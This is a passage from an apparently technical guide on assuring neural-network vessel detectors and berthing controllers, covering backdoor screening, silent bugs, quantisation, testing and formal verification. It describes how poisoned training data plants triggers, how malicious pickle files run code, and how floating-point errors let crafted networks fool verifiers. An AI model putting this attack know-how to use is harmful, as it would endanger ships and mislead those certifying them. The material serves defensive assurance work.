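The evidence comes from small models. In the digit experiment, the patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, even without the added clean pictures. Adding those pictures only spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. An inspector who tried the right patch on the right digits would have found the backdoor with or without the clean pictures.

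The finding means that a shipyard may detect nothing if it trains a trial network on a delivery of pictures alone, even though the same pictures would create a backdoor once mixed with its own. The trial should therefore use the full mixture, and the developer should scan the resulting network as well as measure its score. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's watermark, before mixing, since these could act as triggers.

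### Accepting, retraining or rejecting a bought model

The shipyard should first ask for the weights, the network's design, and a record of who trained it at each stage and on what data. It should then scan the exact version it would install, since fine-tuning may have changed a backdoor in the original. If the scan produces a possible trigger, engineers can print it, place it on real boats, and film them at several distances. They should also try it on a network they trained from random weights on their own pictures. A trigger that fools only the bought network is strong evidence of a backdoor, while one that fools both is probably a natural weakness, which still needs fixing.

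| What the shipyard finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The supplier withholds the weights or cannot explain part of the design | Reject for safety-critical use |
| A trigger works on the bought network but not on the shipyard's own | Reject, and review everything else from the same source |
| The scan raises an alarm that engineers can neither confirm nor explain | Retrain from random weights, or reject if there are too few trusted pictures |
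| The scan finds nothing, but the origin of the first weights or their training data is unknown | Retrain if possible; otherwise accept only where a missed boat cannot by itself lead to a collision |
| The scan finds nothing, trusted parties did all the training, and radar or a lookout covers the same boats | Accept, and record the remaining risk for the approving authority |

"Retrain" here means starting from random weights, with data whose origin the shipyard knows. Training the suspect network further would keep the part that might contain the backdoor. The computation is affordable for a detector with 2.6 million weights, and the main expense is likely to be collecting enough pictures to replace what the network had learned from the general photographs. If the new detector misses more boats than the old one, the shipyard has lost performance to remove a backdoor that may not have existed,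 and should collect more data before installing the new detector.

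## Finding bugs in training code and converted models

A shipyard that trains its own detector no longer relies on a stranger's training, but bugs in its own code can still harm the detector. Suppose the training program mirrors half of the images to add variety, but a programmer forgot to mirror the boxes marking the boats. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a boat at pixel 500 moves to pixel 1,420 while its box stays at 500, over empty water. The program finishes without an error message. The loss falls because the other half of the images are labeled correctly, and the detector finds many boats, though fewer than it should.

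Many programming mistakes crash the program, but a neural network returns an answer for any list of numbers of the right length. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) calls mistakes without obvious symptoms "silent bugs". No single check can catch them all, because the correct result depends on the function, its inputs and the context.

The training loss is also a poor way to detect bugs. *TTrace* (2025), which deals with training spread across several processors, reports that a program with a silent bug can produce nearly the same loss curve as a correct one. The TTrace tool therefore compares values inside the network with those from a trusted reference program. It allows for differences that rounding could cause and reports larger ones as bugs.

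### Where real bugs occur

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source self-driving systems. The three most common kinds of fix corrected path planning (22.9%), errors in how the program passes data around (13.6%) and wrong configuration (7.3%). Only 2.3% concerned how the systems interpret sensor data.

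In one case, the program was supposed to discard signal data from the car's own perception system when the data became too old, but it discarded data from an external source instead, so the old data stayed in use. A ship with a similar bug might match a bounding box from a camera with a radar track from a minute earlier.

The sample contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed by changing a single file, so silent bugs are probably more common than these figures suggest.

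Bugs also occur where software connects to equipment. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, of which 31.48% concerned the interface with different car models. A supplier that fits one detector to ships with different cameras and compasses can expect similar bugs.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 reported problems with programs that convert trained networks to ONNX, a common exchange format. In a third of the failures, the converted network behaved incorrectly. About 75% of the defects were in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

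*An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 36.2% of faults showed no symptoms until the app ran the network on data. About a third of those appeared only as unexpected results. Such silent faults also occur in newer software. *Ekka* (2026) reports that among 70 silent errors in programs that run language models, the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text with lower benchmark scores.

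### From the camera to the bearing

Before an image reaches the network, a program resizes it, orders the colour channels and scales the pixel values. The shipboard version of this program is often new code, written by people who did not train the network. Bureau Veritas recommends identical preprocessing for new data "as far as practicable".

In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) tested how image classifiers running on phones perform when their preprocessing differs from that used in training, introducing one error at a time. A different resizing method changed accuracy by 1–3%, swapped red and blue channels lowered it by 7–19%, and a wrong pixel scale lowered it by up to 20%. Two object detectors were less sensitive, losing up to 4% from swapped channels or a wrong scale.

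A loss of 4 percentage points would lower the best detector in NavEYE from 94.01% to 90.01%, which would still meet a requirement of 90%. The loss might also fall mainly on boats with strong colours, such as lifeboats. Swapping the red and blue values changes an orange lifeboat from (255, 120, 0) to (0, 120, 255), a bright blue, while a white hull doesn't change because its red, green and blue values are equal.

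To catch the swap, engineers run the same raw camera images through both preprocessing programs and compare the arrays that would enter the network. If the arrays differ, Qiu and colleagues' tool swaps the channels back and compares again, and a match confirms that the swap was the bug. The test has to start from raw images. If both versions of the network receive arrays already prepared by the training code, the shipboard preprocessing never runs and the test misses the bug.

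Errors in the code that processes the network's output need a different check. The ship 400 pixels off centre in NavEYE's image lies 14.28 degrees off the bow. If the next function takes radians, the angle becomes 14.28 radians, which is 818 degrees, or 98 degrees after subtracting two full turns. The ship then appears to be on the beam instead of ahead. In the opposite mistake, the same angle in radians, 0.249, is treated as 0.249 degrees, which puts the ship almost dead ahead. Neither mistake affects the detection score, because the boxes are correct.

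A range check catches the first mistake, because this camera sees only about 31 degrees to either side. The check should cover several positions, since a boat at 6.28 degrees would come out close to 0 and pass. Comparing the result with the bearing of a ship whose AIS position is known to be correct catches both mistakes.

### Rounding the weights

Many shipboard processors work faster with 8-bit whole numbers than with the 32-bit decimals used in training. In the simplest scheme, the converter maps each value x to one of 256 levels:

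q = round(255 · (x − min) / (max − min))

If the values run from −1 to 1, the levels are 0.008 apart. A single outlier of 10 widens the spacing to 0.043 for all the other values. For values that depend on the image, the converter estimates the range from a set of calibration images. If these show only overcast days, values caused by sun glare may exceed the estimated maximum, and the converted network reduces them to that maximum.

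Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools. Strict 32-bit conversion changed none of the networks' decisions. Some 8-bit conversions ruined accuracy, which any test would reveal, but others preserved accuracy while changing 2.42–4.07% of decisions.

One converted network corrected 102 of the original's errors but made 114 new ones among 7,854 images, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Two networks converted with the same tool but different calibration images gave different predictions for 3.44% of images.

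When a conversion preserved accuracy, the decisions that changed were mostly on images for which the original network had scored the top two classes almost equally. Rane therefore selected the 200 training images with the smallest margins before converting anything, and flagged a conversion if any decision on these images changed. This check flagged all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and none of the exact conversions. For a vessel detector, the equivalent would be images with boxes just above or below the confidence threshold. Many of these images would probably show small, distant boats.

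The same converted model can also give different results on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit network on several processors. Those that handled the whole-number arithmetic differently gave the same answer on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 images, although the 32-bit version gave the same answers on every processor. On a Qualcomm accelerator, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without an error message, because the chip's software ignored the scales stored in the model file.

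The disagreement doesn't always occur. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that, with another software library, 8-bit results were identical on ARM chips that support different instructions. Engineers should therefore test the exact combination of file, library and chip that the ship will carry.

A small detector with 2.6 million weights may not need rounding, because the weights take up only 10.4 megabytes at 32 bits and NavEYE processes only one image per second. Shin also found that 8-bit arithmetic was slower on two processors without suitable instructions. If the chip accepts only 8-bit networks, the developer should treat the rounded version as a new network and repeat the tests on it.

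### Testing known relations

For most recorded images, nobody has measured the correct bearing of every boat. A metamorphic test doesn't need these measurements because it checks a relation between two of the network's outputs. If b(x) is the bearing the network outputs for image x, and m(x) is the mirrored image, then b(m(x)) should equal −b(x) within a small tolerance. Engineers can run this test on thousands of unlabelled images.

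Road-vehicle researchers have used similar tests. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepTest, which transforms road images to test steering networks, and DeepRoad, which adds rain or snow to such images.

A mirror test misses any mistake that affects both outputs in the same way. The degrees-as-radians bug turns 14.28 and −14.28 degrees into 98 and −98, so the relation still holds. The test can catch a confusion of coordinate frames, such as reporting bearings from north instead of from the bow. With that mistake, a ship heading due east gets 104 and 76 degrees, which are not negatives of each other, but the program still passes if the ship is heading north.

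The relation also has to be true of the component under test. Under the collision regulations, a power-driven ship normally gives way to another crossing from starboard but holds its course for one crossing from port, so a correct planner must behave differently when the scene is mirrored.

### Inserting bugs on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches bugs. Engineers insert a known bug, run the tests, see whether any test fails, and repeat this with many bugs. The table applies this method to the checks above.

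| Inserted bug | Average detection score | Preprocessing and network compared with the training version | Mirrored image | Bearing compared with AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue swapped on board | Only if the drop is large | Found | Probably missed | Missed |
| Degrees read as radians | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Bearing given from north, not from the bow | Missed | Missed | Found unless heading north | Found unless heading north |
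| Bad range for 8-bit rounding | Only if the drop is large | Found | Possibly found | Probably missed |

No column reveals all four bugs, and the average score doesn't reliably reveal any of them. Engineers can learn from a missed bug which test to add.

Bugs in training code take longer to test this way, because each one requires retraining. Training also varies from run to run, so engineers need to train several networks with the bug and several without it to tell its effect from chance. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) used a tool that imitates common developer mistakes to produce 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The standard test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered images exposed 46. Some of the remaining bugs may have been harmless, but an ordinary test set leaves many undetected.

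### Does neuron coverage help?

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A line that no test has run may contain an undiscovered bug. Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because almost every image runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a substitute called neuron coverage, which is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image.

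Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In a six-unit example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, it is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75. Coverage also varies between networks. In DeepXplore, 10,000 digit images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%.

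Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage helps find faults. They generated 2,095 sets of altered images for eight networks, two of which steer cars, and adjusted many of the images to activate more units. They then compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

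*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that in earlier successful tests, the search for adversarial examples probably found the faults, regardless of coverage.

Some defenders of coverage testing respond by proposing better measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys versions that count combinations of units, clusters of outputs or paths through several layers. One of them, NLC, measures how widely the units' outputs vary, but Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower the score. For example, outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it varied by up to 10.42%.

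Others defend a more modest use of coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) offers coverage reports as a way to judge test sets and inspect a network's internals. Harel-Canada and colleagues mainly warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, and do not call the measure useless. The "faults" in their experiments were also adversarial examples, and Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly tested coverage measures on other faults, such as coding mistakes.

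On this evidence, a shipyard should not set a target such as 95% neuron coverage. The list of units that no test activates may still be worth checking, because it would include a backdoor unit that responds only to its trigger. A count of boats in each combination of light, waves and boat type is easier to interpret than neuron coverage when judging whether the test images are varied enough.

### Repairing a faulty network

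The repair depends on where the fault is. A bug in the shipboard preprocessing needs only a code change, but the missing mirrored boxes have already affected the weights, so the developer must correct the code and retrain.

To locate a fault in a converted network, engineers can compare it with the original layer by layer and look for the first large difference. Qiu and colleagues found such a difference at the second layer of a small classifier whose accuracy had collapsed. The cause was a bug in a fast version of one operation, and switching to a slower reference version restored most of the accuracy. Jajal and colleagues mention an automated pipeline for such repairs. The pipeline's developers had found failures in 10 of 36 conversions.

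Ordinary rounding errors are harder to repair this way. Rane restored one type of operation at a time to 32-bit arithmetic, which reversed at most 61% of the changed decisions in any network. Restoring all types together reversed at least 95.7%.

If the network has learned a mistake, developers usually add suitable examples and retrain. They can also edit a few weights directly, but most weights affect many kinds of object. A change that makes the detector find a kayak may make it miss a buoy, so developers have to run the full set of tests after either repair.

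### Securing the software

An attacker can exploit the same software. PyTorch, a widely used training program, has traditionally saved networks in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Opening a malicious file can run the attacker's code before anyone has tested the network. Developers can guard against this by accepting only formats that store plain numbers, such as safetensors, and by opening unfamiliar files on an isolated computer. PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode, but a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 let a crafted file run code even in that mode.

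To know whether such a flaw affects a ship, the developer needs a software bill of materials, which lists every software component and its version. Bureau Veritas asks for a list of libraries and required versions. The list should also include the libraries that those libraries use, such as the one that decodes camera images, because a buffer overflow there could let an attacker take over the computer with a malformed image. A program can compare the list with public databases of known vulnerabilities every day, including while the ship is at sea.

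The shipyard must also ensure that the installed program comes from the code it reviewed. A protected build server can assemble the program, convert the network and sign the result, and the ship's computer can reject anything without a valid signature. An intruder on that server could still get malicious code signed. Building the program on a separate server and comparing the hashes would reveal the change, if both builds normally produce identical files.

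A signature on the original network does not cover the converted one, which is a new file. The build record should therefore link the two and name the source code version, the converter and its settings. For an 8-bit network it should also include the calibration images, since Rane's results show that choosing different images can change several per cent of the network's decisions.

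## Proving that a network stays within limits

A network that handles 10,000 test images correctly can still fail on the next one. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that for every input x in a stated set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a stated safe set S.

For a network that steers a ship to its berth, X could contain every situation in which the ship is less than 20 metres from the quay and approaching it faster than 0.5 metres per second. S could contain every command except more forward thrust. A program called a verifier searches X for a counterexample, an input whose output lies outside S. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if it can eventually prove every true one.

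### Intervals, lines and cases

A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show how verifiers work:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₁ + h₂

Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The claim is that y always exceeds 0.2.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Adding these ranges puts y between 0.1 and 0.9, which does not rule out a value below 0.2.

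The claim is still true. Neither expression inside the brackets is ever negative here, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 2x₁ − 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic failed to show this because it added the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, which cannot occur together, since h₁ is lowest when x₂ is 0.4 and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is 0.2.

Linear bounds avoid this mistake by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. The verifier keeps h₁ as x₁ − x₂ and h₂ as x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. It inserts the range of x₁ only after x₂ has cancelled out in the sum. The result is exact here because neither unit switches between zero and a positive value.

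Suppose that x₂ can now go up to 0.6. The true range of y is still 0.3 to 0.7, but z = x₁ − x₂ now runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so the first unit can switch. The graph of max(0, z) has a kink at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points and is ⅔(z + 0.2). The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier obtains y ≥ 0.1 with α = 0 and y ≥ 0.3 with α = 1, so adjusting α can tighten the lower bound. The upper line gives y ≤ 0.83, which is too loose to prove, for example, that y stays below 0.8.

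Branch-and-bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at most 0.7. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is also at most 0.7. The two cases cover every input, so y stays below 0.8. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again on another unit. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰, but in practice a few splits often determine how most other units behave.

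A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the original example, splitting the range of x₂ into three equal parts lets interval arithmetic show that y is at least 0.23. This works well with few inputs. Splitting five inputs into three parts each produces 243 boxes, but doing the same to the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture would produce more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. Verifiers therefore mostly split on units for pictures.

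### The aircraft case that started the field

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers with little memory. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

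Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer in an encounter that was not simulated. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore built a verifier, described in *Reluplex*. The name combines ReLU, the function max(0, z), with simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its value before the function and one for its value after it. At first it allows pairs of values that do not satisfy the function, then corrects them step by step. It splits a unit into cases only after correcting it five times. Often, splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest.

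Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems within the limit of four hours each, while the best general-purpose solver solved three. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that an aviation engineer might ask for. They proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the remaining four.

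Two of the properties turned out to be false, for different reasons. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. In the other case the fault was in a network, which gave advice that contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. A verifier cannot tell a bad network from a badly written property, so a shipyard would need someone who knows ship handling to review each counterexample.

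### What verifiers can solve now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of similar cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

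Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without branching proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, which gives an idea of how much branching contributes. The table shows the winner's results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
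| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Indoor objects, slight camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs, weights rounded to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Large photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

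The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for VGG-16, the largest network, but some of these tasks allowed only a few pixels to change, so few units could switch. It solved far fewer for the vision transformers, which have about a two-thousandth as many weights but contain more complicated functions than max(0, z). No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks.

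The 94% solve rate may not hold for a shipyard's own problems. The participants voted on which tasks to include, and the developers could tune their tools to them. On the other hand, some task sets leave out easy problems, which lowers the rate. The result shows that verifiers can now easily handle a network the size of ACAS Xu. A berthing network that receives distances, angles and speeds could be about that small, and its developer could write properties for it in the same way.

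### From one decision to the whole manoeuvre

A property of one network covers one decision, but a ship makes thousands of decisions during an approach, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that checks of single networks leave out this closed loop. The omission matters even for ACAS Xu. The reference list of *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) includes a paper titled "Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe" (NNCS stands for neural network control system).

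To verify the loop, engineers need both the network and a model of how the ship moves. They start with a set of possible positions and speeds and calculate which commands the network could give anywhere in that set. From these they calculate every state the ship could reach by the next decision, then repeat the procedure. If none of the resulting sets includes contact with the quay at a forbidden speed, the manoeuvre is safe for every starting point in the original set. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) demonstrated this for aircraft collision avoidance in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. Their guarantee holds as long as the real motion stays within the bounds of the model.

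Small overestimates accumulate over repeated steps. Suppose a ship is up to 10 metres to either side of its intended track, and at each step its network corrects half of the deviation. After one step, the ship is at most 5 metres off. Interval arithmetic treats the deviation, between −10 and 10, and the correction, between −5 and 5, as unrelated, so it gives a bound of 15 metres. After ten steps, the ship is within about a centimetre of its track, but the calculated bound has grown to 577 metres.

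Linear bounds remove this error by keeping the relation between deviation and correction. Another error remains if the verifier encloses the possible states in an upright box after each step. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square 41% wider to contain it. Ten such turns make the box 32 times as wide, although the true region has not grown. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect. Calculating several steps at once reduces it but becomes very hard over long periods. The paper's method uses the safety limits to decide where the calculation needs to be more precise.

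An annual competition covers closed-loop verification, using controllers much smaller than a vessel detector. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks for four tools. In one, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The tools have to prove that a network with five layers of 20 units keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, and the starting speeds are known to within 0.2 metres per second.

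#### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, forbidding the last command before the collision may not prevent it. A ship 10 metres from the quay may already be moving too fast for any command to stop it, in which case the mistake was an earlier command. Retraining the network might correct that mistake but introduce others.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present an alternative in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their controllers divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. The controllers learn by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but an engineer can convert them exactly into a circuit of small lookup tables. The verifier then doesn't have to estimate what the controller might do within a cell.

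When the verifier finds that a set of states leads to a collision, the repair program tries other commands for those states. If none of them works, it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds a solution or reaches the start. The program then changes the commands only in the affected cells, checks that the changes do not conflict, and repeats the verification. If the set of states after some step lies entirely within the set before it, the controller is safe indefinitely.

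Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers for a car following another, a car moving in two dimensions, and a docking spacecraft. They proved that the repair procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe as long as the real motion stays within the calculated bounds. The method can fail to certify a safe controller because it uses overestimates. It also divides the states into cells, which is practical for a few positions and speeds but not for camera images.

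#### Docking a model ship

*Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes the closest maritime result, experiments in which Dietrich and colleagues docked a scale-model ship with safety guarantees but without a neural network. A symbolic method, which works with a finite description of the ship's motion, chose the forward, sideways and turning speeds, and a conventional controller carried them out. The experiments suggest that a guarantee can hold with real water and thrusters, at least in a test basin. No published proof seems to cover a neural network docking a full-size ship.

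Such a proof would need bounds on wind, current and the ship's response to its rudder and propellers. If the bounds are too narrow, a gust can push the ship into conditions the proof doesn't cover. If they are too wide, the calculated region will touch the quay even when the ship would dock safely. The controller in the competition tasks also receives the true position and speed, whereas a real ship has to estimate them from its sensors.

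### Why camera images are harder

A verifier can directly use a condition such as "the quay is less than 20 metres away" because it is an inequality, but "a ship is in view" has no such definition in terms of pixels. If engineers could specify exactly which images contain a ship, they would not need to train a network to recognise them.

Most proofs about perception therefore start from a single labelled image. They show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, such as 2 of 255 brightness levels. This rules out adversarial examples within that limit. It does not cover a boat that has moved one pixel to the left, because pixels at the edge of a white hull against dark water would change by far more than 2 levels. The proof also does not show that the original answer is right. If the network misses a boat in the original image, the proof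 only shows that it will also miss the boat in nearly identical images.

Even these limited proofs often fail. The competition report includes classifiers for small images that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. The best classifier of one design at this limit classified 83.54% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stable for 66.04%. For the best classifier of a wider design, the figures were 85.37% and 60.28%. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each image. The example claim for a vessel detector required stability at the same limit on 95% of images. It allowed attack tests where a proof fails, and on these figures the developer would need them often.

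The competition also included a simplified version of YOLO, the family of detectors to which NavEYE's belongs. The simplified version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes 845 boxes. The property requires the network to keep detecting the same object in at least one box with sufficient confidence, and α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A NavEYE image has 767 times as many pixels. The property applies only to the network's raw output, so the proof does not cover the code that later selects boxes or calculates bearings.

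Some researchers define X by how the camera moves instead of how the pixels change. This is closer to what happens at sea, but the movements are still tiny. In the indoor-object tasks, the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. That turn would move the image from NavEYE's camera by less than a hundredth of a pixel. A ship in waves can roll by several degrees.

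Another approach uses a second network that generates images from a few numbers. In one set of competition tasks, the generator draws a road scene with a car at a chosen distance, and four other numbers control the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates distance as one large network with five inputs, so it can check a statement such as "the car is 10 metres away". α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. This approach allows claims about distance instead of brightness, but only for scenes that the generator can draw, so a proof does not cover a wooden boat in low sun if the generator never learned to draw one.

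The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. A developer could cite it for the claim about slight image changes in the list of claims. The claim about finding small boats in time still needs recorded encounters and statistical evidence, because no one can write that claim as a condition on pixels.

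### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Agate's developer traced part of the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The totals do not separate invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which could put a dangerous network on a ship.

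The organisers can also miss false proofs. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer tasks, a tool called ACT received full marks for reporting proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks. The people who supplied the transformer tasks had also removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

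Rounding causes subtler errors. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

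Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such errors can be exploited in practice. They took a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust for certain images, and used an efficient search to find altered images that proved the verifier wrong. They also constructed networks that caused another verifier to give false results. A dishonest supplier could in principle deliver such a network with a false proof of robustness.

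A proof about a network may not hold for the installed version. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers described as sound compute bounds for an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the installed one rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order. A safety margin helps if the differences are small. In the two-unit example, the lowest true output is 0.3 and the claim requires more than 0.2, so the claim still holds if the rounding error is below 0.1. Conversion to 8-bit numbers can cause larger changes, as Rane's experiments showed. The developer then has to verify the converted network itself or prove a limit on how far its output can differ from the original's.

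#### Proofs that another program can check

Counterexamples are easy to check, since anyone can run the network on the input. For a claimed proof, the verifier can output a certificate that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, confirms independently. The original two-unit example shows how this works. If the claim were false, some input would give 2x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0.2, or

2x₁ ≤ 0.7

The input range also requires

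−x₁ ≤ −0.4

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 2. Finding them may take a long search in a large network, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition. In general, the inequalities have the form Ax ≤ b, and the checker confirms that the multipliers λ satisfy λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) specifies these checks with exact fractions, so nothing is rounded. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, the checker needs a certificate for each one and must confirm that together they cover all inputs.

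The checker must then be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the built-in checker of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have therefore written a separate checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove properties of the checker. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), directly proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, so researchers work on verifying the smaller checker instead.

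Certificates can be extremely large, because a proof may contain many thousands of cases. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived but the proof does not require. Their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, although its organisers call this a long-term goal. Until the leading tools produce them, a shipyard can run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement, though the two could share a rounding error. For a small berthing network, it may be better to choose a slower verifier whose proofs a separate program can check. The shipyard should store the certificate with the exact network file, the input set and the property, because a retrained network needs a new proof.

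## Testing in simulation and at sea

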